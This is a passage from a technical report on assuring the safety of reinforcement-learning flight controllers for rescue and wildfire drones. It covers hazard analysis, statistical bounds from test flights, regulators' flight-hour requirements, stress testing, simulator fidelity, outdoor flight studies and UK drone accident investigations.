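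Next, the analysts draw the *control structure*, which shows who or what sends commands and what information comes back. On the valley flight, the incident commander instructs the pilot, the pilot supervises the policy, and the policy sends velocities to the autopilot. The analysts then go through each command and look for *unsafe control actions*, which lead to a hazard in a particular context. There are four kinds, shown here for the command to descend:

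| Kind of unsafe action | On the valley flight |
|---|---|
| The command is missing | A helicopter approaches and the drone stays at its height |
| The command itself causes the hazard | The drone descends onto a ground team |
| The timing or order is wrong | The drone starts down after the helicopter has come round the ridge |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The drone levels off while still at the helicopter's height |

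Finally, the analysts work out *loss scenarios*, the reasons why each unsafe action might happen, and turn them into requirements. At this step, before the team simulates any flights, they would find that the valley drone needs a separate traffic detector. Simulations that didn't include a helicopter would not reveal this need, however many the team ran.

STPA does not say how likely any of this is, and the list is only as good as the people who write it.

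### Splitting the mission instead of the controller

STPA works best when analysts can connect a command to the part of the controller that issued it. A network that turns sensor readings directly into movement has no separate part for avoiding obstacles. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) therefore divide the mission into phases instead of dividing the network.

The developer trains the policy on the complete mission, so that it can learn behaviour spanning several phases, and then tests it on one phase at a time. The developer can define the phases by the order of events, by expert judgement, or by grouping situations in which the network's neurons respond similarly. For each phase, the developer searches recorded flights for the four kinds of unsafe action.

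The developer then makes the test conditions harder. Senczyszyn and colleagues list random sensor noise, a camera view up to half blocked, sensor delays of up to five frames, slow or noisy motors, fog, moving obstacles, and wind up to 40 mph (18 m/s). The developer can use the results to restrict where the drone may fly or to retrain the policy. For example, if landings fail in wind, the developer can add windier training flights or penalize hard touchdowns in the reward. The cycle repeats until the policy meets its safety requirements.

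The number of flights needed to test every combination grows quickly with the number of conditions. Six conditions at five levels each make 15,625 combinations, or 312,500 flights at 20 per combination. That many flights may be practical in a fast simulator, but not in one that renders realistic camera images.

Testing phases separately can also miss problems in the transitions between them. A test of obstacle avoidance might start with the drone level and steady, but in a real search the drone may approach a tree fast and tilted after a turn. A policy with memory also carries that memory over from the previous phase. The developer can reduce this problem by starting each test from states recorded at the end of the previous phase, but should still test complete missions.

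### What the forest study found

Senczyszyn and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadrotor that delivers a package in a forest. They modelled it on the Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized research drone, and gave it a laser scanner, satellite navigation and motion sensors. The simulated drone had to stay below 15 m/s, keep at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and deliver the package within 0.5 metres of the target. They used 50 trial runs to choose the training settings, then trained the policy for 20 million steps.

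The team split the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing, but published results only for obstacle avoidance. The drone started at a fixed distance from the obstacle and had to reach the same distance on the far side. Each condition had 20 flights:

| Obstacle | Wind | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One tree | None | 100% |
| One tree | 2.25 m/s | 100% |
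| One tree | 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| One tree | 9 m/s | 55% |
| One tree | 18 m/s | 40% |
| Cluster of three trees | None | 90% |

The drone violated its minimum separation even in calm air with one tree, on flights that counted as successes. The team traced the failures mostly to avoidance commands that were too weak beside the three trees, and sometimes too weak and sometimes too strong in the wind.

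They then planned more training, with 3 million steps at each wind level and an extra penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They give no results for the retrained policy, citing lack of space. The study therefore shows that the method finds weaknesses, but not whether retraining fixes them.

The 40% success rate in 18 m/s wind is suspicious. A drone limited to an airspeed of 15 m/s would drift backwards in an 18 m/s headwind, and a real Crazyflie weighs about 27 grams. The result suggests that the simulated wind affected the drone much less than real wind would, or that it often came from a favourable direction.

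### Is the policy safe up to 4.5 m/s?

Senczyszyn and colleagues' results contradict their conclusion that the policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with obstacles of unchanged size and wind up to 4.5 m/s. The policy broke one of the system's safety constraints, to keep at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, even with no wind. It also failed once in wind of 4.5 m/s. If its true failure rate were one tree in 20, the drone would have a 64% chance of failing at least once while passing 20 trees.

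Even the perfect scores are weak evidence. If the policy fails on a share p of flights, the chance of n flights in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{20}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/20}=0.139$$

A policy that fails on almost 14% of flights would still pass 20 in a row about one time in 20, so the calm-air result cannot rule out a failure rate that high.

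With one failure in 20, the calculation has to include the chance of exactly one failure as well:

$$(1-p)^{20}+20\,p\,(1-p)^{19}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=0.216$$

The failure rate at 4.5 m/s could therefore be as high as 21.6%. Its two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.13% to 24.9%, which is far too wide to support a deployment limit.

The study does show that wind is a serious problem for this policy. Nine failures in 20 runs at 9 m/s give an interval of 23% to 68% for the failure rate, well above any plausible rate in calm air. But the differences between no wind and 4.5 m/s, and between 9 m/s and 18 m/s, could easily be due to chance.

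A developer who needs a wind limit should test many more speeds between 4.5 and 9 m/s. *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control* (2025) describes software that automatically increases gusts or payload until the controller fails. The developer should then set the operating limit some margin below the first failures and test it on new flights, because testing it on the same flights used to choose it makes the evidence look better than it is.

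### The rule of three

For small failure rates, the calculation has a simple shortcut. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

$$n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.0$$

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. The same works for a rate λ per flight hour, because the chance of T hours without a failure is e^(−λT):

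$$e^{-\lambda T}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad T\approx\frac{3}{\lambda}$$

Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 flight hours takes 3,000 flight hours without a failure, and showing one below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000. At half an hour per flight, that is 6,000 and 60,000 flights.

Even thousands of short tests can amount to few flight hours. Suppose the valley drone passes 100 trees an hour and is allowed at most one loss of control per 1,000 hours. That is at most one failure per 100,000 trees, and to show this the developer needs 300,000 simulated passes without a failure, compared with 20 in the forest study. The 10,240 short flights that Tan and colleagues ran for each policy total only 51 hours, so the policy that never collided could still have a collision rate as high as 0.06 per hour.

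The rule also means that a drone must be much better than the target to be likely to pass. A drone that just meets the target, losing control once per thousand hours on average, has only a 5% chance of flying 3,000 hours without a failure. For a 90% chance, it must lose control no more than once in about 28,500 hours on average, which is about 28 times better than the target.

### The flight hours regulators accept

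Aviation authorities use this arithmetic in the *functional-test-based* route, which lets a drone's designer demonstrate reliability through representative test flights. EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* (2022) states the rule of three explicitly and counts losses of control per flight hour. The hours assume no failures:

| Level | Maximum losses of control per hour | Hours in the EU | Hours in the UK |
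|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL I | 10⁻¹ | 30 | 30 |
| SAIL II | 10⁻² | 300 | 300 |
| SAIL III | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| SAIL IV | 10⁻⁴ | Not considered feasible | 30,000 |

The UK figures come from the CAA's *GM1 Article 11 Annex E*. Ten drones flying eight hours a day would take just over a year to reach its 30,000 hours, so the EU's view seems closer to what a small manufacturer could manage.

Besides enough flight hours, EASA requires the tests to cover everything the operator intends to do, including flights at the limits of the drone's abilities, and to use the operator's procedures and crew training. The 2022 guidance adds that operators may employ pilots with limited experience, so a campaign flown entirely by experts could make the drone look safer than it would be in normal use. An applicant can replace some flight hours with ground or laboratory tests if EASA agrees that they give at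 least the same confidence. These might include simulation, but nothing suggests that a developer could simulate all 3,000 hours.

An operator can also build up flight hours at a lower SAIL. In an example from EASA, an operator flies at SAIL II over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre. After 3,000 hours with no loss of control, the authority could allow SAIL III flights over areas with up to 5,000, if everything else stayed the same. Several operators may combine their hours if their drones, procedures and training are equivalent.

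This route suits a learned controller in one respect, because the flights test the policy together with its safety filter, autopilot and crew. A bad command that the filter corrects doesn't count as a loss of control, and the test doesn't require anyone to explain the network's 200,000 weights.

Testing by flight hours suits learned controllers badly after a failure. EASA wants a root-cause analysis, and possibly a design change and extra tests to show that the earlier hours are still valid. In extreme cases, the extra tests amount to starting again. The root cause of a bad command from a neural network may be hard to find, and the obvious fix, retraining, changes the policy's behaviour everywhere. On statistical grounds alone, one failure would raise the requirement from 3,000 to about 4,740 hours if the drone were unchanged.

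Treating all hours as equal is also a problem. The CAA warns that operating time may not allow an accurate analysis of software, and asks for methods such as model checking or development assurance as well. EASA likewise says the flights only partly meet its system-safety requirement. Unlike a motor, which wears out at a fairly predictable rate, a frozen policy fails in particular situations. If strong gusts occur in 5% of the test hours, 3,000 hours include only 150 gusty ones, and the policy's failure rate in gusts could still be 3/150, or one loss of control every 50 hours.

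### Searching for failures on purpose

Failures are rare, so waiting for them to occur by chance wastes most of the simulated flights. *Adaptive stress testing* instead searches for failures with an adversary like the one in adversarial training, but uses it to test a finished controller. The adversary is a program that learns through RL which gusts, sensor errors and movements of other aircraft make the drone fail.

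A search that looked only for failures would choose absurd conditions, such as a hurricane with every sensor broken. The tester's reward therefore also depends on how likely the disturbances are. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) sets out the loop:

1. The tester chooses a disturbance.
2. The simulator applies it and lets the controller respond.
3. The simulator returns the disturbance's likelihood and whether a failure has occurred.
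4. The tester uses these to improve its next choices.

Suppose an extreme gust with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would drive the drone into a tree. Two moderate gusts, each with a probability of 1 in 20, would do the same if they coincided with a position error with a probability of 1 in 10. If the three events are independent, the combination has a probability of 1 in 4,000, so it is the more likely failure and the tester should prefer it. A person writing test cases might well try only the extreme gust.

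The method is convenient for neural networks because the tester does not need access to the controller's internals. Guo, Brittain and Wei (2023), in *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*, applied it to a learned system that keeps aircraft apart.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes the method's use on a prototype of ACAS X, the family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. The tests found several categories of near mid-air collision, and the results went to the developers and into the system's certification case. The method was also used to search for encounters in which ACAS X did worse than TCAS, the older system it was meant to replace. A rescue team could similarly search for situations where a retrained policy crashes and the previous one doesn't.

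In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS sXu, a collision avoidance system for small drones. They searched for encounters in which two aircraft came within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically of each other. They found such encounters under various conditions, and a neural-network tester was significantly better at finding them than an earlier one based on tree search. They then grouped the near-collisions into categories that developers could work on. The results do not give a collision rate, because the tester was deliberately causing near-collisions.

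Developers can also save computing time by predicting which tests are worth running. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) uses a quick model to estimate how close a drone will come to the obstacles, and runs the slow simulation only on promising layouts. The method ranked first against the entrants in the 2024 and 2025 UAV Testing Competitions and second in 2026. However, the resulting flight paths were not consistently diverse, so a developer could fix the same failure many times while missing a different one.

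### Estimating the rate from biased tests

*Importance sampling* makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, give the estimate as

$$\hat{\mu}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,F_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

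N is the number of simulated flights, and F is 1 if the flight fails and 0 otherwise. The weight w is p/q, where p is the probability of the flight's conditions in real operation and q is their probability in the test.

Suppose a severe gust occurs on one valley flight in 1,000, half of those flights crash, and no others do. The crash rate is then one in 2,000. In 10,000 ordinary simulated flights, the developer would expect five crashes but could easily see two or eight. If the developer instead simulates 1,000 flights and adds the gust to half of them, about 250 crash. Each crash is weighted by the gust's real frequency divided by its simulated frequency, 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.002/1,000, or one in 2,000. This method uses a tenth as many flights, and its estimate typically varies by only about 5% due to chance.

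This precision depends on having guessed correctly which conditions are dangerous. Only 500 of those flights were calm, and even with no crashes among them, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.6% for the calm-weather crash rate, which is 12 times the estimated total crash rate.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, give a formula that accounts for such hidden failures:

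$$\varepsilon=\hat{\mu}+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat{V}\ln(2/\beta)}{N}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\,W$$

The true rate is below ε with confidence 1 − β. V̂ measures how much the weighted results vary, and W is the largest possible weight. Mixing ordinary flights into the test limits W, which cannot exceed 2 if half the flights are ordinary. For the 1,000 valley flights, β = 0.05 gives an ε of about 1.8%, almost all of it from the last term. The best estimate is 0.05%, but the 1.8% bound is weaker than the 0.3% bound from 1,000 ordinary flights without a crash. With 100,000 flights, ε falls to about 0.07%, roughly what ordinary simulation would achieve.

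In a car-braking simulation, Dietrich and colleagues found that the error in their bound shrank almost in inverse proportion to the number of runs, while the ordinary method's error shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of that number. They also tested a quadrotor, but in their abstract they claim the faster improvement only for the car.

Long flights add another problem because every time step multiplies the weight by another factor. If the tester makes each disturbance 1% more likely than in reality, a half-hour flight of 9,000 steps has a weight below 10⁻³⁸ and contributes almost nothing to the estimate. Delecki and colleagues address this by training a network to choose disturbances according to the system's current state, so it can learn to apply the strongest ones where they affect the outcome most. They report more accurate estimates than earlier methods on four test problems.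 A drone developer can also simulate short encounters, such as passing one tree, and estimate separately how often each occurs.

Stress testing and importance sampling therefore work best together. Stress testing finds dangerous conditions that nobody thought of, and importance sampling estimates how much those conditions add to the failure rate. A developer who wants a guarantee still needs many ordinary flights in case both methods missed something.

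### What a simulator has to get right

These figures apply only to the simulator. Running 3,000 simulated hours may take only a few days, but if the simulator has no downdraughts, a low failure rate doesn't show that the drone can handle them. EASA therefore asks applicants to justify the simulated environment, as described earlier.

Testing a simulator's code doesn't show that the simulator matches real flight. *Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering* (2026) describes a fixed-wing drone simulator with crosswinds, vertical gusts and turbulence. Its software tests include checks that the aircraft and wind models give reproducible results. The study explicitly excludes aerodynamic validation, flight tests and *hardware-in-the-loop* tests, in which the real flight computer runs on simulated sensor data. Researchers can use such a simulator to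 compare controllers fairly under identical conditions, but not to support a claim about losses of control per real flight hour.

A simulator can be less realistic when it is used to find failures than when it is used to show that failures are rare. If a stress test produces a crash, engineers can examine the case and decide whether it could happen in a real flight. To conclude from crash-free tests that failures are rare, they have to trust everything in the simulator, including how often each condition occurs.

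The developer should measure gusts at the height where the drone flies, near ridges and the edges of woods, and show that the simulated gusts have similar strength, duration and direction, because simulating wind as an average speed with random variation is not enough. The policy can issue 25 commands while a gust builds over five seconds, but only one if the gust arrives in a fifth of a second. The simulated drone must also tilt, drift and brake like the real one in the same wind. In the earlier example, the safety filter needs 12.5 metres to brake the drone from 10 m/s, and a 2-metre error in the simulated braking distance would use up the filter's whole allowance for position error.

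The simulation has to model both how smoke affects the sensors and the updraughts from the fire that produces it. A "fog density" between 0 and 1, as in *RL-STPA*, means little until the developer matches it to a distance at which the camera can still detect a tree. Real smoke is also patchy, and a laser scanner may register it as a solid object. The developer should record sensor data through real smoke at known distances, then check that the simulated sensors detect, miss and falsely report obstacles about as often as the real ones.

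The terrain model needs the obstacles that the drone could hit, including dead branches, leaning trunks and power lines, which a forest of identical cylinders leaves out. The developer can survey a few sample plots and count the obstacles missing from the model. Simulated ridges must also block satellite signals, the radio link and the view of an approaching helicopter, because these problems tend to occur in the same places as turbulent wind. A simulator that samples each problem independently will make the combination look far too rare.

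Simulated sensor faults need realistic durations as well as sizes. Besides the persistent position errors described earlier, real sensors can freeze, drop out or report old values. Engineers can use flight logs to find how often these faults occur and replay the recorded faults to the policy. Hardware-in-the-loop tests are useful because they include the real computer's delays.

Recorded flights can also supply the test scenarios. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) describes Surrealist, a tool that recreates a real drone flight in simulation and then generates harder versions of it. If the recreated flight doesn't match the recording, the harder versions aren't trustworthy either. A match is encouraging, but the simulator may still become inaccurate as the conditions get harder.

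The rule of three also applies to validating the simulator. If the simulator correctly predicts whether the drone crashes on 60 real flights, it could still be wrong on 5% of flights, which is 100 times the allowed crash rate of one in 2,000. Comparing measured quantities is much more informative than comparing crashes, because 60 flights give thousands of measurements of drift, braking distance and detection range. The developer can use the simulator's largest errors on these measurements to set wider margins before running the simulation again.

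## Flight tests, operating records and human supervision

Errors in a simulator show up only when the policy flies a real aircraft. Researchers have flown RL policies outdoors among trees, around pillars and through smoke, mostly without crashing, but the published flights are few and very short. Police and rescue services have much more flying experience, apparently all with conventional controllers.

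### From the race track to the forest

The best-known success for learned control on a real drone came from racing. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called Swift. One network found the gates in the camera image, and a policy trained by RL commanded thrust and rotation rates. Swift raced three human champions on an indoor track and won 15 of 25 races. In eight of its ten losses, it collided with a gate or with the opponent. This record is good for racing, but a search drone that crashed on about a third of its flights would be useless.

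Four studies from 2025 and 2026 tested learned policies outdoors and give enough detail to compare. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the valley drone. Its policy turns depth images into velocity commands for an ordinary autopilot, and flew a 7 kg DJI drone past pillars in a field and a courtyard. In *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Lee, Rathod and colleagues, 2025), the network chose thrust and heading, and some of the flying was under dense trees. In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a drone crossed a forest using a policy that sets thrust and tilt, backed by a safety filter. *Autonomous Drone for Dynamic Smoke Plume Tracking* (Pal, Sharma and colleagues,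 2025) describes a policy trained to keep a drone inside a smoke plume by choosing among seven movements.

| Study | Outdoor flights | Wind | Outdoor result | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutta and colleagues | 24 | Crosswinds up to 3.9 m/s | All reached the goal, no collisions | 98.9% success at the same speed limit |
| Lee and colleagues | 20, of which 5 in forest | Not stated | No crashes | 86% success |
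| Zhang and colleagues | Number not stated | Not stated | Over 35 m of forest at an average of 7 m/s | 73.75% success at 7 m/s |
| Pal and colleagues | Number not stated | 4.9–6.7 m/s, gusts to 8.8 m/s | Inside the plume 72.7% of the time | 85–95% of the time in unsteady wind |

None of the four states whether a safety pilot stood by or had to take over. A flight can end without a crash only because a pilot took over in time. A developer who wants to use such flights as evidence should count every intervention as a failure unless a replay shows that the policy would have recovered.

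The crash-free records are also very short. The flights by Lee and colleagues cover 589 metres in just under five minutes. By the rule of three, a drone that crashed 37 times per flight hour would still have a 5% chance of flying that long without a crash. The 24 flights by Dutta and colleagues last less than four minutes in total. Together, the two teams flew for about eight and a half minutes, compared with the 3,000 failure-free hours linked to SAIL III.

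### What counted as success

Dutta and colleagues counted a flight as successful if the drone stopped within a metre of the goal, as measured by the same positioning device the policy used. On 18 flights that device relied on a camera and motion sensors, and its readings drifted by up to 3 metres. Tape measurements showed that the drone stopped an average of 2.27 metres from the goal on those flights and 0.81 metres on the other six, which used satellite navigation.

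The drift in the drone's position estimate didn't cause collisions because the pillars still appeared in the depth images the policy used to steer. Drift would matter much more at the edge of the permitted volume, because that boundary doesn't appear in any camera image.

As published, the reward in that study gives the policy 0.08 points for crashing and deducts one point for running out of time, so a drone stuck in a dead end could score better by hitting a wall. The policy did struggle with dead ends in simulation, because it couldn't easily backtrack. The published reward may be a misprint, and a reviewer should ask whether it is.

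Zhang and colleagues' indoor tests are more informative than their forest flight because the indoor results include failures as well as successes. They flew each of four obstacle courses ten times at each of three speeds, for a total of 120 flights. One of the 40 flights at 5 m/s failed, as did three of the 40 at 7 m/s. The filter is supposed to keep every command inside a "provably safe set", but it accounts for only the nearest obstacle point that the depth camera has found. In simulation at 9 m/s, the policy failed on more than half of its flights even with the filter on. Some of those failures may have been drones that got stuck, but the proof doesn't guarantee that a drone will finish its flight.

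The forest flight used a different policy, trained with fewer obstacles and a higher speed limit. It covered 35 metres at 7 m/s, so it lasted five seconds. This shows that fast flight among real trees is possible, but such a short flight provides almost no evidence of how often the drone would hit one.

Other researchers have adjusted the test to suit the policy. In *AirGym* (2025), a learned controller flew a little over 20 metres through a small forest at up to 1.5 m/s. The team kept it about half a metre above the ground to keep the canopy out of the camera's view, because the simulator had no canopy. This is a sensible way to get a first flight, but the declared operating conditions should then include that height.

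Success rates also omit near misses. *Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter* (2026), which includes real forest flights, measures the smallest distance to an obstacle as well. In simulation, this measurement showed that one policy avoided collisions only by swerving violently at the last moment.

*Field evaluation and optimization of a lightweight autonomous lidar-based UAV system* (2025) offers a better model for test design. It describes a drone that steers with a laser scanner and conventional path planning, reports 15 flights in most conditions, and counts collisions with small branches separately from failed flights. In the difficult forest, the original system completed 6 of 15 flights and hit 22 small branches, while the improved system completed all 15 and hit two. In the easier forest, the improved system completed only 12 of 15 flights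 at the same target speed, so chance can still strongly affect the results of 15 flights.

Learned flight among trees can go much worse than the two clean records above suggest. *AutoFly* (2026) describes a network that flies a drone using written instructions and camera images, though it isn't clear that its training involved RL. In a campus forest with swaying branches, the drone reached its target on 55% of flights and collided on 35%.

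### The smoke test

Policies for wildfire drones are further from being ready for use. Chandra and Ng tested theirs in simulation, as did Webb and colleagues. Chandra and Ng acknowledge that their simulated fire spread predictably, which made its behavior easier to learn.

Pal and colleagues tested their learned controller over an open field in Minnesota, using a smoke generator instead of a fire. The study is valuable because they also flew a conventional *PID controller* for comparison. A PID controller steers in proportion to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. In the two hardest simulated winds, the learned controller stayed in the plume about 15 percentage points longer than the PID controller. In the field, the advantage was 1.5 points, and the PID controller stayed closer to the middle of the plume.

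The learned controller's advantage over the PID controller in simulation almost disappeared in the field tests, so the paper is wrong to say that these tests "corroborate" the simulation. The tests don't show that the PID controller was better either, because the team couldn't reproduce the same smoke for both controllers and doesn't give the number of flights.

The simulated wind may be part of the reason. The simulated crosswind described as "high-frequency" took 50 seconds to swing from one side to the other and back, while real gusts build in seconds. The wind in the field was also mostly stronger than in the simulated tests. Neither controller faced heat, updraughts, trees or other aircraft, so the tests are evidence only about following smoke. There is still no comparable flight over a wildfire.

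### Why policies fly differently outdoors

The size of the sim-to-real gap is hard to determine from these studies. The drones flown by Dutta, Lee and Zhang had better results in reality than in simulation because the real courses were easier. For example, the simulated trials by Lee and colleagues included a maze-like mine where every planner they tested failed. To measure the gap, a developer has to fly the same course in simulation and in reality.

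*ASTER* (2026) compares simulated and real flights of a quadrotor carrying a hanging load. Top speeds matched within 6%. A single loop took 0.98 seconds in simulation and 1.34 in reality, which is 37% longer, though the paper calls the differences in time slight. The difference was 9% for a double loop. A policy's real flights can therefore match simulation well on one measure and badly on another, so the developer has to check the measure that the safety argument uses.

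The power system is one cause. The drone flown by Lee and colleagues needed a thrust command about 15% higher than expected to hover. The team had measured its motors on a bench, where the battery voltage didn't sag and the frame didn't disturb the airflow. The drone sank under a policy trained only with ordinary gravity, because the policy commanded only the thrust that should have balanced the drone's weight.

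Delay is another problem. In simulation, the same team found that a simpler attitude controller lagged by about 200 milliseconds. At 15 m/s, the valley drone covers 3 metres in that time. Cameras, processors and radio links add further delay.

Dutta and colleagues imitated wind and control errors by randomly changing the drone's movement by about 5% at each step. Like the random position errors discussed earlier, these changes mostly cancel out, whereas a steady crosswind keeps pushing the drone in one direction. With the autopilot's help, their policy coped with a steady crosswind of almost 4 m/s, well below the 10 m/s suggested for the valley.

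Sensors may be the worst of the four. *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a drone that learned to recover from a tumble. Simulation and reality differed most in how far the drone drifted, mainly because its optical-flow sensor, which estimates motion from the passing ground, sometimes became highly unreliable. *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests* (2025) reports that earlier trials had noisy depth readings around thin branches, and position drift because one patch of forest looks much like another. Pal and colleagues had to adjust the camera's exposure and colour settings before each deployment. On a rescue drone, that adjustment would be a step in the operating procedure that could be done wrong.

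### What training and measurement recover

Randomised training works well when the developer randomises the right parameter. Lee and colleagues varied the strength of gravity between simulated flights, with a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s², or about 15% of normal gravity, so the policy could not rely on one thrust value and had to learn to correct its height from its measured velocity. On the real drone, the policy first commanded 1.3 times the nominal hover thrust, then held its height. The evidence is unusually clear because the team flew the same test with and without the randomisation.

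The thrust error was about one standard deviation, so the policy's training had included many errors of that size. An error of 45% would be three standard deviations, and very few training flights would have included one close to that size.

Dutta and colleagues transferred a policy trained on a simulated 0.75 kg drone to a real one ten times as heavy. They varied the mass by only 10% in training, so the transfer probably owed less to randomisation than to the autopilot, which could already make a heavy drone follow velocity commands. Smooth commands also helped. The team penalised jerky ones in training, and in simulation the policy kept its success rate as the drone grew heavier, while an earlier policy with jerkier commands did not. For the valley drone, this supports keeping the learning in guidance and leaving the motors to conventional software.

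The alternative is *system identification*, which means measuring how the real aircraft behaves. The Swift team recorded real flights, worked out how the drone's movement and position estimates differed from the simulator's, added those differences to the simulator and trained the policy further. This captures errors that nobody thought to randomise, but it ties the result to the recorded conditions, which for Swift were those of one indoor track. A rescue drone would need recordings in wind, with a weak battery and with a worn propeller.

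A controller can correct some errors during flight. The tumbling drone used a conventional controller that compares its commands with the measured motion, and this seems to have made up for part of the difference between model and aircraft. Such a controller can compensate for a weak motor but not for an inaccurate sensor, because it relies on the sensor's measurements to detect errors.

### The mine drone that retraced its steps

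Most rescue drones have a function that brings them home when the radio link fails. *Safety assurance challenges for autonomous drones in Underground Mining Environments*, by Ryan, Badyal and colleagues, describes how a team led from the University of York tried to build one for a mine and assemble the safety evidence for it. The team ran into difficulties even though the function involves no learning.

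A pilot flies the drone into newly blasted side tunnels that are too dangerous for people. If the link drops, the drone can't land where it is, because nobody could fetch it and a damaged battery might ignite methane or coal dust. It also has no satellite navigation to guide it back. Its camera faces forward, so on the way back it records the tunnel from the opposite direction, and the drone can't match those images to the ones from the way in. Turning round to map both directions would use up the battery, and extra sensors would add weight and shorten the flight. Reflective survey markers hang from the roof of the main tunnel, but reflective material interferes with depth cameras.

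The team's first version therefore recorded all the pilot's commands and played them back in reverse. This route is longer than necessary, but it was clear of obstacles a few minutes earlier.

A drone that replays its commands in reverse may not retrace its outward path, because dust in the rotors, draughts and motion-sensor errors can all take it off course. The main tunnel is about 10 metres wide, so a drone that starts in the middle with a heading error of 5 degrees reaches the wall in just under 60 metres. Rocks may also have fallen since the outward flight. The hazard analysis therefore added requirements that the drone use the markers to find its position, steer around new obstacles, and hover near a marker if it can't find a route.

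Ryan and colleagues planned to rely heavily on simulation, since they couldn't keep interrupting a working mine and their test space had none of its heat and dust. The simulator reproduced the shape of a mock-up of the tunnels accurately. It failed as safety evidence for other reasons:

- The tunnel walls had no collision detection, so a drone that drifted into one would pass through it. A test that checked only whether the drone got home could count this as a success.
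- The simulator had no draughts, no natural drift in the motion sensors and no realistic computing delay, although drift was the main danger.
- The same test gave different results on different runs, so the team could check the general behaviour of the software but not its coverage of possible routes.
- The requirements for using markers, avoiding new obstacles and handling a blocked route never appeared in the simulated flights.
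- Nobody had quality assurance for the simulation tools themselves.

In simulation, the team quickly found a logic error that prevented the drone from reversing its commands, and they saw enough drift to decide that the drone needed the markers. They concluded that simulation was useful for early design but might provide only limited assurance for a finished design.

These gaps would be more serious with an RL policy. Someone who writes a return-home function knows that real walls are solid, even if the simulated ones aren't. Training in that simulator would not teach a policy to avoid walls, and the policy might learn to take a short cut through them.

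### What rescue drones use today

The automation in current accident records is limited to returning home, automatic landing and obstacle avoidance. No learned controller appears in the records discussed here, and there seems to be no public evidence that any rescue or fire service flies drones with controllers trained by RL. Manufacturers rarely explain how their obstacle avoidance works, so some products may contain other learned parts, such as software that recognises objects in camera images.

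The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) has investigated several drone losses during police and rescue work. One occurred on a police flight over Poole on 19 November 2020 and is described in the AAIB's *UAS DJI Matrice M210 Version 1 Safety Recommendation Document*. One of the drone's two batteries disconnected shortly after take-off, which limited its top speed. At 400 feet, the wind was stronger than forecast, above the manufacturer's limit and faster than the drone could fly. The drone drifted out of sight, lost its link, began an automatic landing when the battery ran low, and hit the wall of a house. The pilot had 14 hours of flying experience, two of them in the previous 90 days, according to the AAIB bulletin.

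A policy in that position would be controlling an aircraft quite unlike the one it trained on. If the valley drone could manage only 8 m/s in a 12 m/s wind, it would drift backwards at 4 m/s, or 240 metres a minute, whatever velocity the policy commanded. Varying the drone's mass by 10% in training doesn't prepare a policy for this. The policy needs the drone's remaining top speed as an input, and something should end the flight while the drone is still over safe ground.

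Wind also started the sequence of events that led to a drone crash in Brixton in 2018 (AAIB, 2019). The drone couldn't hold its position, and a position warning combined with an automatic return to trigger a software error that made it try to land in the wrong place. It lost its link on the way down, probably because a five-storey building blocked the signal, and hit a tree. Each backup would probably have passed a test on its own, but the crash came from the two acting together in a wind that nobody had planned for.

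Wind is not necessarily the cause when a drone is lost on a windy day. During a search for a missing person in Halifax in 2019, an emergency-service drone began to vibrate after 45 seconds, stopped responding properly and flipped over. The wind was gusting to 28 knots (14 m/s), but the AAIB (2019) identified no cause. The AAIB also reported that a police drone on a training flight in Leicester that year lost power when a motor failed after the drone had flown in rain.

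Drones have hit cables more than once. In August 2025, a drone taking off in Sheerness hit an overhead cable and then struck a member of the public (AAIB, 2026). The drone belonged to Kent Police, who were looking for a suspect, and the injured person was a child, according to the BBC's *Inquiry after child hurt in police drone crash*. In May 2026, a drone surveying power lines flew into one while its pilot was relying on obstacle avoidance that wasn't designed to detect them (AAIB, 2026).

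These accounts can't be used to calculate a failure rate because they don't include the number of hours flown safely. Many are short reports based largely on what the pilot said, and the AAIB warns that it can't assure their accuracy. They don't show whether a learned controller would do better or worse. They are most useful as a list of test cases: loss of half the battery power, wind stronger than forecast, two backups triggered at once, and a cable that the sensors miss.

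### The collision over Los Angeles

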